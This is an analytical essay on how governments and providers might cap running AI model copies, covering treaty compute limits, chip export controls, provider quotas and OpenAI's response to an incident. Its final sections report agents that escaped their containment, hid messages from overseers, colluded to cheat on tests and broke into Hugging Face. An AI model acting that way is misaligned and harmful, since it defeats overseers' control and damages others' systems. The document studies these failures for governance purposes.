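Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long training would take outside the monitored facilities. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 of these chips would need about a week to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Together, the 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

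A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and could probably find one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A limit of 16 is therefore already ambitious, but they say the coalition might have to lower it to eight.

The limit applies to chips that are in the same place, have a fast connection or work together on a task. Many small, separate groups of chips could therefore run copies outside the monitored facilities. The draft forbids governments from splitting up clusters to avoid monitoring and requires reasonable efforts to track chip sales, but it would allow genuinely separate small owners.

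Network limits that block training and allow inference still let people use powerful models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, so the proposers think governments could not stop people from running them. They do think it is feasible to prevent large amounts of further training.

### More copies of the same models

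The treaty might increase the number of copies at first. If a ban on training had led OpenAI to use all its chips for inference in 2025, instead of an estimated 44%, it could have run about 2.3 times as many copies. The effect would resemble that of a rule requiring all compute to be used for external inference, except that the treaty does not require the copies to serve external users.

Later growth would depend on the supply of chips. The coalition could limit annual chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion". Scher and colleagues propose this to stop any country from stockpiling chips, then leaving the treaty and quickly developing superintelligence. The limit would also be the treaty's nearest equivalent to a cap on copies, but they do not propose a figure for it.

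The treaty would also restrict research into better AI methods, including those for inference, and into faster or more efficient chips. If that worked, the number of copies each chip could run would grow much more slowly, whereas better algorithms would steadily weaken Aguirre's fixed cap. But the research ban would be very intrusive, and hard to enforce when a few people with ordinary computers can make progress.

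A halt would only partly protect workers. It would prevent new models from taking over jobs that current ones cannot do, and Scher and colleagues mention mass unemployment as a further reason to support it. But employers could keep adding copies of existing models for work those models already do well, as long as there were chips to run them.

Scher and colleagues left inference mostly free because they thought existing models were not dangerous enough to need tighter control. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute substantially to creating superintelligence. They also thought it was much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether copies of an old one are doing forbidden work.

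That assumption looks weaker now. A year later, by Anthropic's account, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. If governments adopted the treaty today, the copies it allowed could probably do much of the research it banned. The proposers foresaw this possibility and wrote that once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control inference as well as training. They expected those controls to be more invasive, which is one reason they wanted to stop early.

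### Reinforcement learning

Permitted inference can also contribute directly to training. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and its work as an agent. The model uses inference to write many attempts at a problem, known as rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

*SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating rollouts, the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, can take 70% of the computing resources when each attempt may run to 16,000 tokens. The paper predicts that rollouts will take up even more of the training time as developers train models on longer tasks, such as those that agents do. For a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, one round of attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. Developers generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve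 customers, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

A device that measures only network traffic might therefore mistake much of a reinforcement-learning run for ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart raised a similar problem in 2024. They wrote that if inference to generate training data came to dominate the cost of training, network limits would not prevent it and might not slow training much. They treated this as a future possibility.

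Reinforcement learning still differs from serving customers in ways that a check might detect. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* notes that every update changes the model, so the developer has to keep generating attempts with the new weights. Sending those weights to the chips that generate the attempts creates traffic that a network limit could slow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test how much difference this would make. They warn that the limits may not work against reinforcement learning, or against methods that train only a small fraction of the weights.

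MIRI's treaty defines training to include reinforcement learning, so a company could not exceed the 10^23 limit on further training of an old model by calling the work inference. The limit covers the whole process of adjusting the weights, which presumably includes generating the attempts the model learns from. It is less clear whether the limit would also cover text that copies had written for another purpose before the developer used it for training.

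This answers the legal objection, but inspectors would still have to find the violation. At the estimated speed of OpenAI's inference hardware in 2025, a forbidden run of 10^23 operations would take less than 15 minutes and use only about 1% of one day's permitted computation. Its operator could also spread the work over weeks.

The treaty therefore does not depend on network limits alone. Operators would have to declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. The coalition could also limit the chips' speed or memory bandwidth, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. These methods would give inspectors a better chance of recognising reinforcement learning, but they require much more access than monitoring a network switch by camera.

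Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods for using inference much more effectively would be a major risk to the treaty. Their last resort is to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify with enough confidence. If inspectors found it too hard to distinguish reinforcement learning from ordinary customer use, this rule could shut down far more copies than a limit on chip production would, including copies that were only answering customers.

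## United States limits on inference chips sold to China

MIRI's treaty would limit how many chips the world makes. The United States already limits how many advanced chips China can buy and how powerful those chips can be. It wants to keep American companies ahead in AI and to keep computing power away from China's military. Although the rules were not designed to cap copies, the number of copies a country can run depends on its chips, so the rules show what happens when a government tries to ration chips.

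### Why memory bandwidth matters

To generate each token, a chip running a single session must read the model's active weights, meaning the weights used for that token. Nvidia's H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes a second. If a model's active weights take up 49 gigabytes, the chip can read them at most 4,800 / 49 ≈ 98 times a second, so the session gets at most 98 tokens a second.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with earlier American export rules. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimates that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes versus 80) and reads it faster (4.0 TB a second versus 3.4), according to *Ban the H20* (Somala). When few sessions share a chip, the H20 writes about 20% more tokens a second than the H100.

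The table below shows how the ranking depends on session length. The figures are upper limits in tokens per second for a model with 49 billion weights, all active, at one byte each, and a cache of 200,000 bytes per token, as in the first section's example.

| Chip | One session | Chip full of 10,000-token sessions | Chip full of 1,000-token sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 82 | 970 | 1,700 |
| H100 | 69 | 650 | 6,600 |
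| H200 | 98 | 1,570 | 10,200 |

The H20 generates about 50% more text than the H100 when sessions are long. When sessions are short, so many fit in memory that the H20's slow arithmetic limits its output, and the H100 generates almost four times as much text. The H20 also takes longer to process long prompts, because a chip processes a prompt's tokens together, which requires a lot of arithmetic.

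Software can also change the ranking. Somala reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek found a way to shrink the cache by more than 90%. With a cache one tenth the size, the 10,000-token sessions in the table would perform like the 1,000-token ones, and the H100 would again be far ahead. A limit on bandwidth alone could become less effective as caches shrink.

### How the H20 fitted the rules

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, revised the limits. It used total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

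The 2023 rules covered every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains. They also covered some slower chips with a high "performance density", to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small chips. These thresholds did not cover chips with a TPP below 2,400 and a performance density below 3.2, however fast their memory was.

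Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made more than 1 million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. An H20 has about a sixth of an H100's arithmetic speed, so by that measure 1 million H20s equal about 170,000 H100s, enough for 2.4 million of Epoch AI's digital workers. But when each chip runs few sessions, an H20 is worth 1.2 H100s, and the same chips could support more than 17 million. The Bureau's measure, arithmetic speed, could therefore understate the number of copies about sevenfold.

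By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP wanted the American government to stop the sale and add memory bandwidth to its export limits. It also argued that the buyers would probably break a separate ban on using American chips in Chinese supercomputers. To comply, they would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 chips each, which IFP thought unlikely because AI companies benefit so much from large sites. Even if they had complied, they could have run millions of separate copies.

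Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it that H20 exports would violate the supercomputer ban. The government reversed its position within months. It cleared the H20 about half a year before the H200, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the company's revenue from AI chip sales in China, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026).

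### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect on 15 January. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau previously presumed it would refuse licences to export such chips to China, but it now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions.

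IFP had asked for this kind of bandwidth ceiling, but the Bureau set it well above the H200's 4,800 gigabytes a second. For a model with 49 gigabytes of active weights, a chip at the ceiling could generate about 133 tokens a second in a single session. An operator can still go faster by splitting the weights across several chips, so the rule does not cap a copy's speed.

An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. It must describe the buyer's security and confirm that the chips are not for military use. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The exporter must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. None of these conditions limits how many copies of a model the buyer runs or how much of its computing power it uses for inference.

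The rule states the volume cap in two slightly different ways. Its introduction limits shipments to China and Macau to 50% of the product shipped to U.S. customers for use in the United States. The operative text applies the 50% to total TPP instead of the number of chips, and compares exports of a given chip with all American shipments of that chip since it first went on sale. For a single type of chip, both versions allow the same number.

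This cap rises with American sales. Nvidia can export one H200 to China for every two bought by American customers, so 2 million American sales would allow 1 million exports. The cap will level off as American companies switch to newer chips. A new chip made only for China could not qualify, because it would have no American sales. The cap does not cover chips already in China, chips made by Chinese companies or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

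Tang and Tran report that some unnamed researchers expected the rule to allow just under 1 million H200s. At Epoch AI's ratio of about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent, that many chips could run about 15 million digital workers. Epoch's 90% interval for the ratio gives a range of 800,000 to about 600 million. The calculation assumes that every chip is used only to run models, and that Chinese models are as efficient as GPT-5. The true number might be higher because the H200 has more memory than the H100, which lets it generate more than twice as much text when sessions are long.

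One million H200s would provide nearly as much computing power as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A limit that high would not tightly restrict the number of copies, though the buyers would have had to share the chips. Engadget reports that by May 2026 the United States had approved ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 altogether.

### How many chips arrived

Far fewer H200s reached China than American law allowed, mainly because the Chinese government blocked them. In May, Nvidia had not delivered any to the ten approved companies. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that by November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. By Epoch's ratio, the chips in Hong Kong could have run nearly 9 million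 digital workers, compared with about 150,000 for each company that received 10,000 chips.

Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with the figure of 600,000 H200s. It reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this covers every licensed chip in Nvidia's Hopper family, not just the H200. Even if all $2.4 billion were for H200s, 600,000 of them would have cost only $4,000 each, about a third of what Chinese companies had agreed to pay for the weaker H20. So either Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters, or it has not yet recorded them, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

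On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its sales forecast included none. It gave no reason and did not say whether it would resume shipments. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. As of December, American law still allows licensed H200 sales, but Nvidia is not shipping any.

Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips. Tang and Tran describe reports that it sometimes let companies import foreign chips only if they also bought a minimum share of domestic ones, under a "70:30" ratio. Engadget adds that the Chinese government worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200s because they have to pass through the United States before export. The United States requires this detour so that it can test the chips and collect its 25%.

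### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Copies of a model can run in any country, so a Chinese company can use chips abroad instead of importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its rules on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could rent time on these chips, apparently legally. Some may also have bought advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries without a licence (Quartz, 2026). In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that companies based in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they take delivery (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

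In November the government restricted renting as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips could run about 11,000 digital workers, so the limit is much tighter than the cap on H200 exports.

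The threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" ones, not to China's total use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole. If 100 unlinked data centres each rented 700 H100s to Chinese companies, none would exceed the threshold, but together they could run about 1 million digital workers. Tang and Tran had warned months earlier that if customers can split a job across ten clusters, a regulator may need a threshold ten times lower, which would bring many more ordinary users under scrutiny.

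The Bureau says it aims to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, so it may not be very concerned about a gap that mainly helps inference. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because it does not consider them the same threat. The rule also depends on where the customer is based, regardless of whose model the customer runs, so an American company can still host a Chinese open-weight model.

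Data centres already above the threshold had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. The government also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates and, with exceptions for American companies, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

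The rule might not survive a legal challenge. The Bureau now claims that its 2023 rules already covered rentals of computing capacity, but it had previously advised that they were outside its rules because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also backed a bill to give it power over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A government that wanted to cap copies by controlling rented chips would do better to settle its legal authority first.

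### The dispute over selling chips

Supporters of restrictions argue that inference now helps build better models as well as run them. IFP and Somala both cite reasoning models, AI-written training data and reinforcement learning. Somala adds that more inference chips let a country run more AI research agents at once, so even a small lead could compound. The Bureau's concerns include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

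Somala also wanted the government to act early because inference chips stay useful for a long time. He estimated that a chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70% of a current chip's inference performance. That now looks too high, since even if Nvidia's newer GB300 performs half as well as predicted, an H200 has only about a quarter of its inference capacity. Still, an H200 sold today can run copies of a model for years, and the United States cannot take it back.

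The main argument for selling the chips is that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Money that Alibaba cannot spend at Nvidia may go to Huawei, which can use it to improve its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials hoped that H200 sales would slow China's push for chip independence while still denying it the newest chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

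Beijing's response has weakened this argument. American permission to sell cannot create much dependence if the Chinese government limits imports and makes companies buy domestic chips anyway. Tang and Tran concluded that the H200 policy helped China with its immediate shortage without changing its long-term plans. But Chinese companies have wanted Nvidia's chips enough that Beijing had to restrain them, and it might relent if the shortage got worse.

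The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the remote-access rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the company's total revenue would not suffer because it had a large backlog of orders. If she is right, then while chips are scarce the rule will shift many of them to other buyers without reducing the number of model copies the world can run.

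### Have the limits held back AI in China?

Executives at Chinese AI companies say that the limits hurt them. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the bans on chips, never money. When the United States restricted rented chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that this "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. These executives would benefit from looser rules, but their claims are supported by a sharp rise in Chinese companies' orders for H20s after DeepSeek released its models, which suggests that companies needed more hardware to serve new users.

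Chinese-made chips have not made up the shortfall. Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its best AI chip, the Ascend 910C, and 300,000 of an older one in 2025. Somala reports that the 910C reached 60% of an H100's inference performance after DeepSeek optimised its software. Tang and Tran say that 1 million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Accepting the full quota would therefore have at least roughly tripled China's supply of new comparable chips that year.

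Better software makes up for some of the shortage. Somala calculates that if China had a fifteenth of the hardware but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference as the United States. He bases the efficiency figure on OpenAI's o1 costing about 27 times as much to run as DeepSeek's R1. But the difference in cost between two models is weak evidence of how efficient each country is overall, and American companies can copy efficient methods once they learn of them. Somala also notes that Chinese companies bought many chips in 2023 and later underused them. Those chips were too scattered to train a large model, but they could run models for customers.

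Smuggling and concealment make the effect even harder to measure. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain over 2 million silicon dies for its AI chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. If they did, official export figures understate the hardware available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad.

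No source gives a count of the model copies running in China, so nobody can say how many more there would be without the rules. The evidence that hardware limits constrain deployment is fairly good but indirect, because it comes from how companies respond when they are short of chips. They queue for them, rent them abroad and redesign their models to need fewer. The evidence on the size of the effect is much weaker.

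Once a chip is in China, American officials can do little to check who uses it. Tang and Tran note that buyers can resell chips or hide the real user behind a shell company. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country a chip is in, but it seems to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Early versions of such location checks are accurate to within a few hundred miles. These checks could help investigators decide which missing chips to look for, but Nvidia says its software cannot switch a chip off.

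## Quotas and shutdowns at companies that serve models

A company that serves a model to customers can see much more about how its chips are used than an export official can, because every request goes through its computers. It knows which account sent each request and how many input and output tokens the request used, and it can refuse further requests. AI companies already use these controls to bill customers, prevent abuse and share out scarce capacity, so a government that wanted to cap copies would not have to invent them. However, the controls mostly apply to customers, and a cap would also have to cover the copies that companies run for themselves.

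### What providers can already limit

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, documented in May 2026. The most direct is a quota, or rate limit, under which the provider refuses a customer's requests beyond a set number per minute. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while Tier 4 allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. A token quota resembles Aguirre's metered chip licences, except that the provider's software enforces it.

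These quotas are commercial, and a customer who wants more copies can usually buy them. OpenAI, for example, moves customers up through its paid tiers once they have spent set amounts, which range from $5 to $1,000. Each quota also limits only one customer, so a provider that doubles its number of customers may run twice as many copies without changing anyone's quota.

All four providers tie requests to an account, but their identity checks vary. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in certain circumstances. The providers' checks are less thorough than those of banks. Providers also record how many tokens each request used, often with separate figures for the prompt, the model's reasoning and cached text. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but approved customers can arrange for it to keep none.

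A provider can also stop copies that are already running. Anthropic's policy is to slow the requests of a customer who breaks its rules, then suspend the account, then close it. Retiring a model stops every copy the provider serves, but providers normally give customers notice so they can switch to another model.

### From requests to running copies

If a provider accepts 1,000 requests a minute and each takes three minutes, then all the requests from the last three minutes are still in progress, which makes 3,000 copies. In general,

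copies running = requests per minute × minutes per request.

The same quota allows 50 copies to run at once if each request takes three seconds, and 60,000 if each takes an hour. A quota on requests therefore caps copies only if the provider also limits how long each request can run. The provider could do this by limiting the length of the answer. At 50 tokens a second, a maximum of 9,000 tokens would stop the model from writing for more than three minutes.

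The table applies the formula to Anthropic's Tier 4 quota, which allows up to 4,000 requests a minute when prompts are short. If each prompt has 20,000 tokens, the limit on input tokens reduces this to 500.

| Time per request | Copies, short prompts | Copies, 20,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds (a 300-word reply) | about 530 | about 70 |
| 3 minutes | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 hour | 240,000 | 30,000 |

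Other limits on length or output may well rule out the largest numbers, but an official who knew only the request quota could still be wrong about the number of copies by a factor of several hundred.

A quota on output tokens would work better, because it needs no separate limit on duration. A quota of nine million output tokens a minute would allow 3,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second, or 6,000 at half that speed, though customers usually have little control over speed.

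Agents complicate the count because they send a new request each time a tool returns a result. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents each made a decision about every 80 seconds in August. If each decision took one request, they would have needed 22,500 requests a minute. Six Tier 4 quotas would have covered that if each request had fewer than about 2,700 input tokens. If each request had 20,000 input tokens that counted toward the limit, the agents would have needed 45 quotas.

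A provider could also count copies directly by adding one when a request starts and subtracting one when it ends. OpenAI's six quota measures cover requests and tokens per minute and per day, plus images and audio per minute, but none counts the requests running at once. A direct count should be easy to add, though the provider would still need a rule for whether to count agents waiting for a tool.

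### One customer with many accounts

A limit on each customer gives people a reason to open more accounts. A thousand accounts on Anthropic's lowest tier would have a combined quota of 50,000 requests and 30 million input tokens a minute, which is 12.5 times the requests and three times the tokens allowed to one Tier 4 account. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, and Ansari lists it among the threats from users. Providers could look for accounts that share a payment card or behave alike, but a careful user could vary both.

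Customers can also multiply their quotas without lying. AWS sets separate quotas for each region and model, so a customer may get more quota by using another region. Anthropic prevents one version of this by counting requests that must be processed in the United States against the same quota as requests that can be processed anywhere. But AWS and Google also serve Anthropic's models, so a customer who reaches the limit at one company can go to another. The companies would have to share customer records to stop this.

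One account sometimes serves thousands of people, such as when a software company builds a model into its product. A strict limit per account would hurt that company even if each of its users ran only one copy. The company could apply the limit to each user instead, but then a regulator would depend on thousands of small companies to check identities.

A cap on a provider's total number of copies would avoid most of this, since it would not matter who used each copy. It would suit a government worried about jobs, but a government worried about one person directing many agents would still need to know which accounts belonged to the same customer, because a single customer could use a large share of the total.

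### How ready the controls are

Ansari assessed twenty ways of governing inference. Some monitor what a system does, some verify that the monitoring is accurate, and others restrict the system. Ansari used research papers and providers' documentation to rate how close each was to practical use, and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | quotas, token records, account identity, suspension |
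| Near-term, two to three years | 2 | secure hardware that proves which program it ran |
| Requires research, five to ten years | 2 | mathematical proof that a given model produced an output |
| Speculative | 1 | energy measurements for each request |

"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, whether or not a regulator could rely on the results. Token records are in this group, for example, although outsiders have to take the provider's word for them.

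The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Their statistical agreement was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it.

Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would work against adversaries with different roles and capabilities. The mechanisms work best against ordinary users. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against users with few resources, but only six against users with moderate resources and three against states.

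Seventeen of the 20 mechanisms were inadequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself, mainly because the state could use its own computers, where a provider's counters and quotas do not apply. The other three offered only partial protection: secure hardware, cryptographic signatures on agents' reasoning and tool calls, and rate limits. Ansari gave rate limits partial credit because the state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous for a cap on copies, since a government running a million copies for its army or laboratories would not need to sell anything.

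A company that serves models could also break a cap, and it controls the records that inspectors would use to catch it. Ansari rated only secure hardware and signatures as adequate against a medium-capability operator. Signatures can show that a provider's model produced a particular tool call, but not how many other copies were running. Secure hardware could help more, because an inspector could require the program that counts copies to run inside it. Chips with this feature exist, but none of the four providers offers it to customers who send requests to its models.

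### Customer checks at cloud companies

Cloud companies that rent out chips could keep a separate set of records. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the American government require these companies to identify their customers, much as banks must. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare most customers and adjust it over time. Cloud companies would keep records on customers above the threshold and report any high-risk ones. The government would need staff to run and enforce the scheme, and agreements with other countries to support it.

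Egan and Heim designed the scheme for companies that develop frontier models. According to Ansari, Heim and other colleagues later broadened the idea, arguing that cloud companies could also secure hardware, verify what customers report and enforce rules.

A threshold for inference would be much harder to set, because customers can divide their copies among suppliers, much as they can under the American rule on rented chips. At the speeds assumed earlier for OpenAI, one H100 runs about nine copies. Someone who rented 100 H100s from each of ten cloud companies could run about 9,000 copies, and a threshold of 1,000 chips at each company would miss all of them. The government could lower the threshold or make cloud companies combine their records, but either change would cover many of the small customers that Egan and Heim wanted to spare.

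A cloud company also knows how many chips it rents out, but not how many copies run on them. If an AI company rents a whole data centre, the cloud company may have a record of one customer while the AI company serves a million. The record of rented chips would still help an inspector check the AI company's own count of copies. A company that reported 5,000 copies on 100,000 H100s would need to explain why the count was so low, though long sessions, an unusually large model or idle chips might account for it.

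If the checks applied to everyone who sends requests to a model, providers would receive too many small requests to investigate each one, and software would send many of them. Providers would presumably check customers when they opened accounts and again if their use changed sharply.

Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveilling communications and notes that privacy law may not allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement. A simple cap would need less information than most rules on inference, since a provider could count the running copies from the start and end times of requests, without keeping any of the text. An inspector who wanted to know which copies were cooperating would probably have to read some of the text.

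It is also unclear which country would enforce the rule. A person in one country can send a request to a provider based in another, which may process it in a third on chips designed in a fourth. Ansari points out that many countries have few large training clusters, so most of their influence is over how companies deploy models. Such a country could limit the copies that serve its residents, but this would do little to limit copies that serve people elsewhere.

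### Legal thresholds for training

Regulators could not count copies using existing compute thresholds either. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A since-revoked US executive order required companies to report models above 10^26 FLOP. Britain is developing a voluntary code with comparable benchmarks. Ansari found that none of the three sets a threshold for inference, though the comparison leaves out US state laws.

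OpenAI's inference hardware performed an estimated 10^25 operations a day in 2025, equal to the EU's threshold for the entire training of a model. The threshold applies in the same way regardless of how many copies of the model its developer runs.

Developers may also be able to stay under a training threshold by using more inference. In an example from Ansari, a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by training one with 10^24 FLOP and letting it reason longer or try each problem many times. The regulator would then have the least information about the models that rely most on inference.

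Pistillo, whose legal analysis Ansari cites, argues that the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions. But Ansari considers it unclear what a company would have to do about its internal inference. This uncertainty matters for a cap because the quotas that companies set for customers don't limit internal copies.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

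According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in May, although OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work separately. One team noticed some of this messaging late that month. But when heavy activity by the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the people handling it did not know how important the messages were. Their repair erased the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to communicate.

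Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, mainly to help one another cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators agreed with OpenAI to look only at the agents' behaviour, so they did not assess the company's safeguards, and nearly all their data came from that week.

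A cap on the number of copies would have had to be very low to prevent this. More than 50 agents posted messages within a few hours of the first message, and they quickly found a way to cheat that worked across the test. Limits on individual agents would not have been enough, because the agents shared their work. One agent passed its results to another that had the same task and a larger budget.

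Aguirre's limit on linked computation comes closer to addressing the problem, but even a much lower limit would have worked only if OpenAI had known which agents were linked. If an inspector had asked in June for a list of cooperating groups, OpenAI would probably have described most of these agents as working alone.

OpenAI also ran these internal tests with weaker safeguards than its public services have. It reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it did not use the software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. Both results come from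 OpenAI's own work after the incident.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not start shutting down the test runs until 19 July, when a security alert prompted it to act. The agents had broken into Hugging Face eight days earlier. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights, which presumably kept staff from starting new copies.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider pause immediately after the incident. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, which effectively limited those jobs to zero copies. OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

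OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A company can therefore stop a large class of internal copies without closing its public service, although OpenAI says the new safeguards were very costly and delayed its research. In its August posts, OpenAI does not say how many copies it stopped.

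OpenAI then set rules for stopping agents more quickly. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that hour, 1,200 agents each writing 50 tokens a second would produce 216 million tokens. By METR's figures for GPT-5, this is enough to do software work that would take a person roughly 200 to 2,000 hours. OpenAI hopes eventually to shut down severe cases automatically.

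The monitoring also uses computing power, about 20% as much as the inference it monitors. If a company's hardware was already fully occupied, monitoring all of its inference would reduce the number of copies it could run by about a sixth. A rule requiring close monitoring would therefore act as a mild cap even if it set no limit on the number of copies.

In September, another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The company said it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that customers' copies kept running during the pause.

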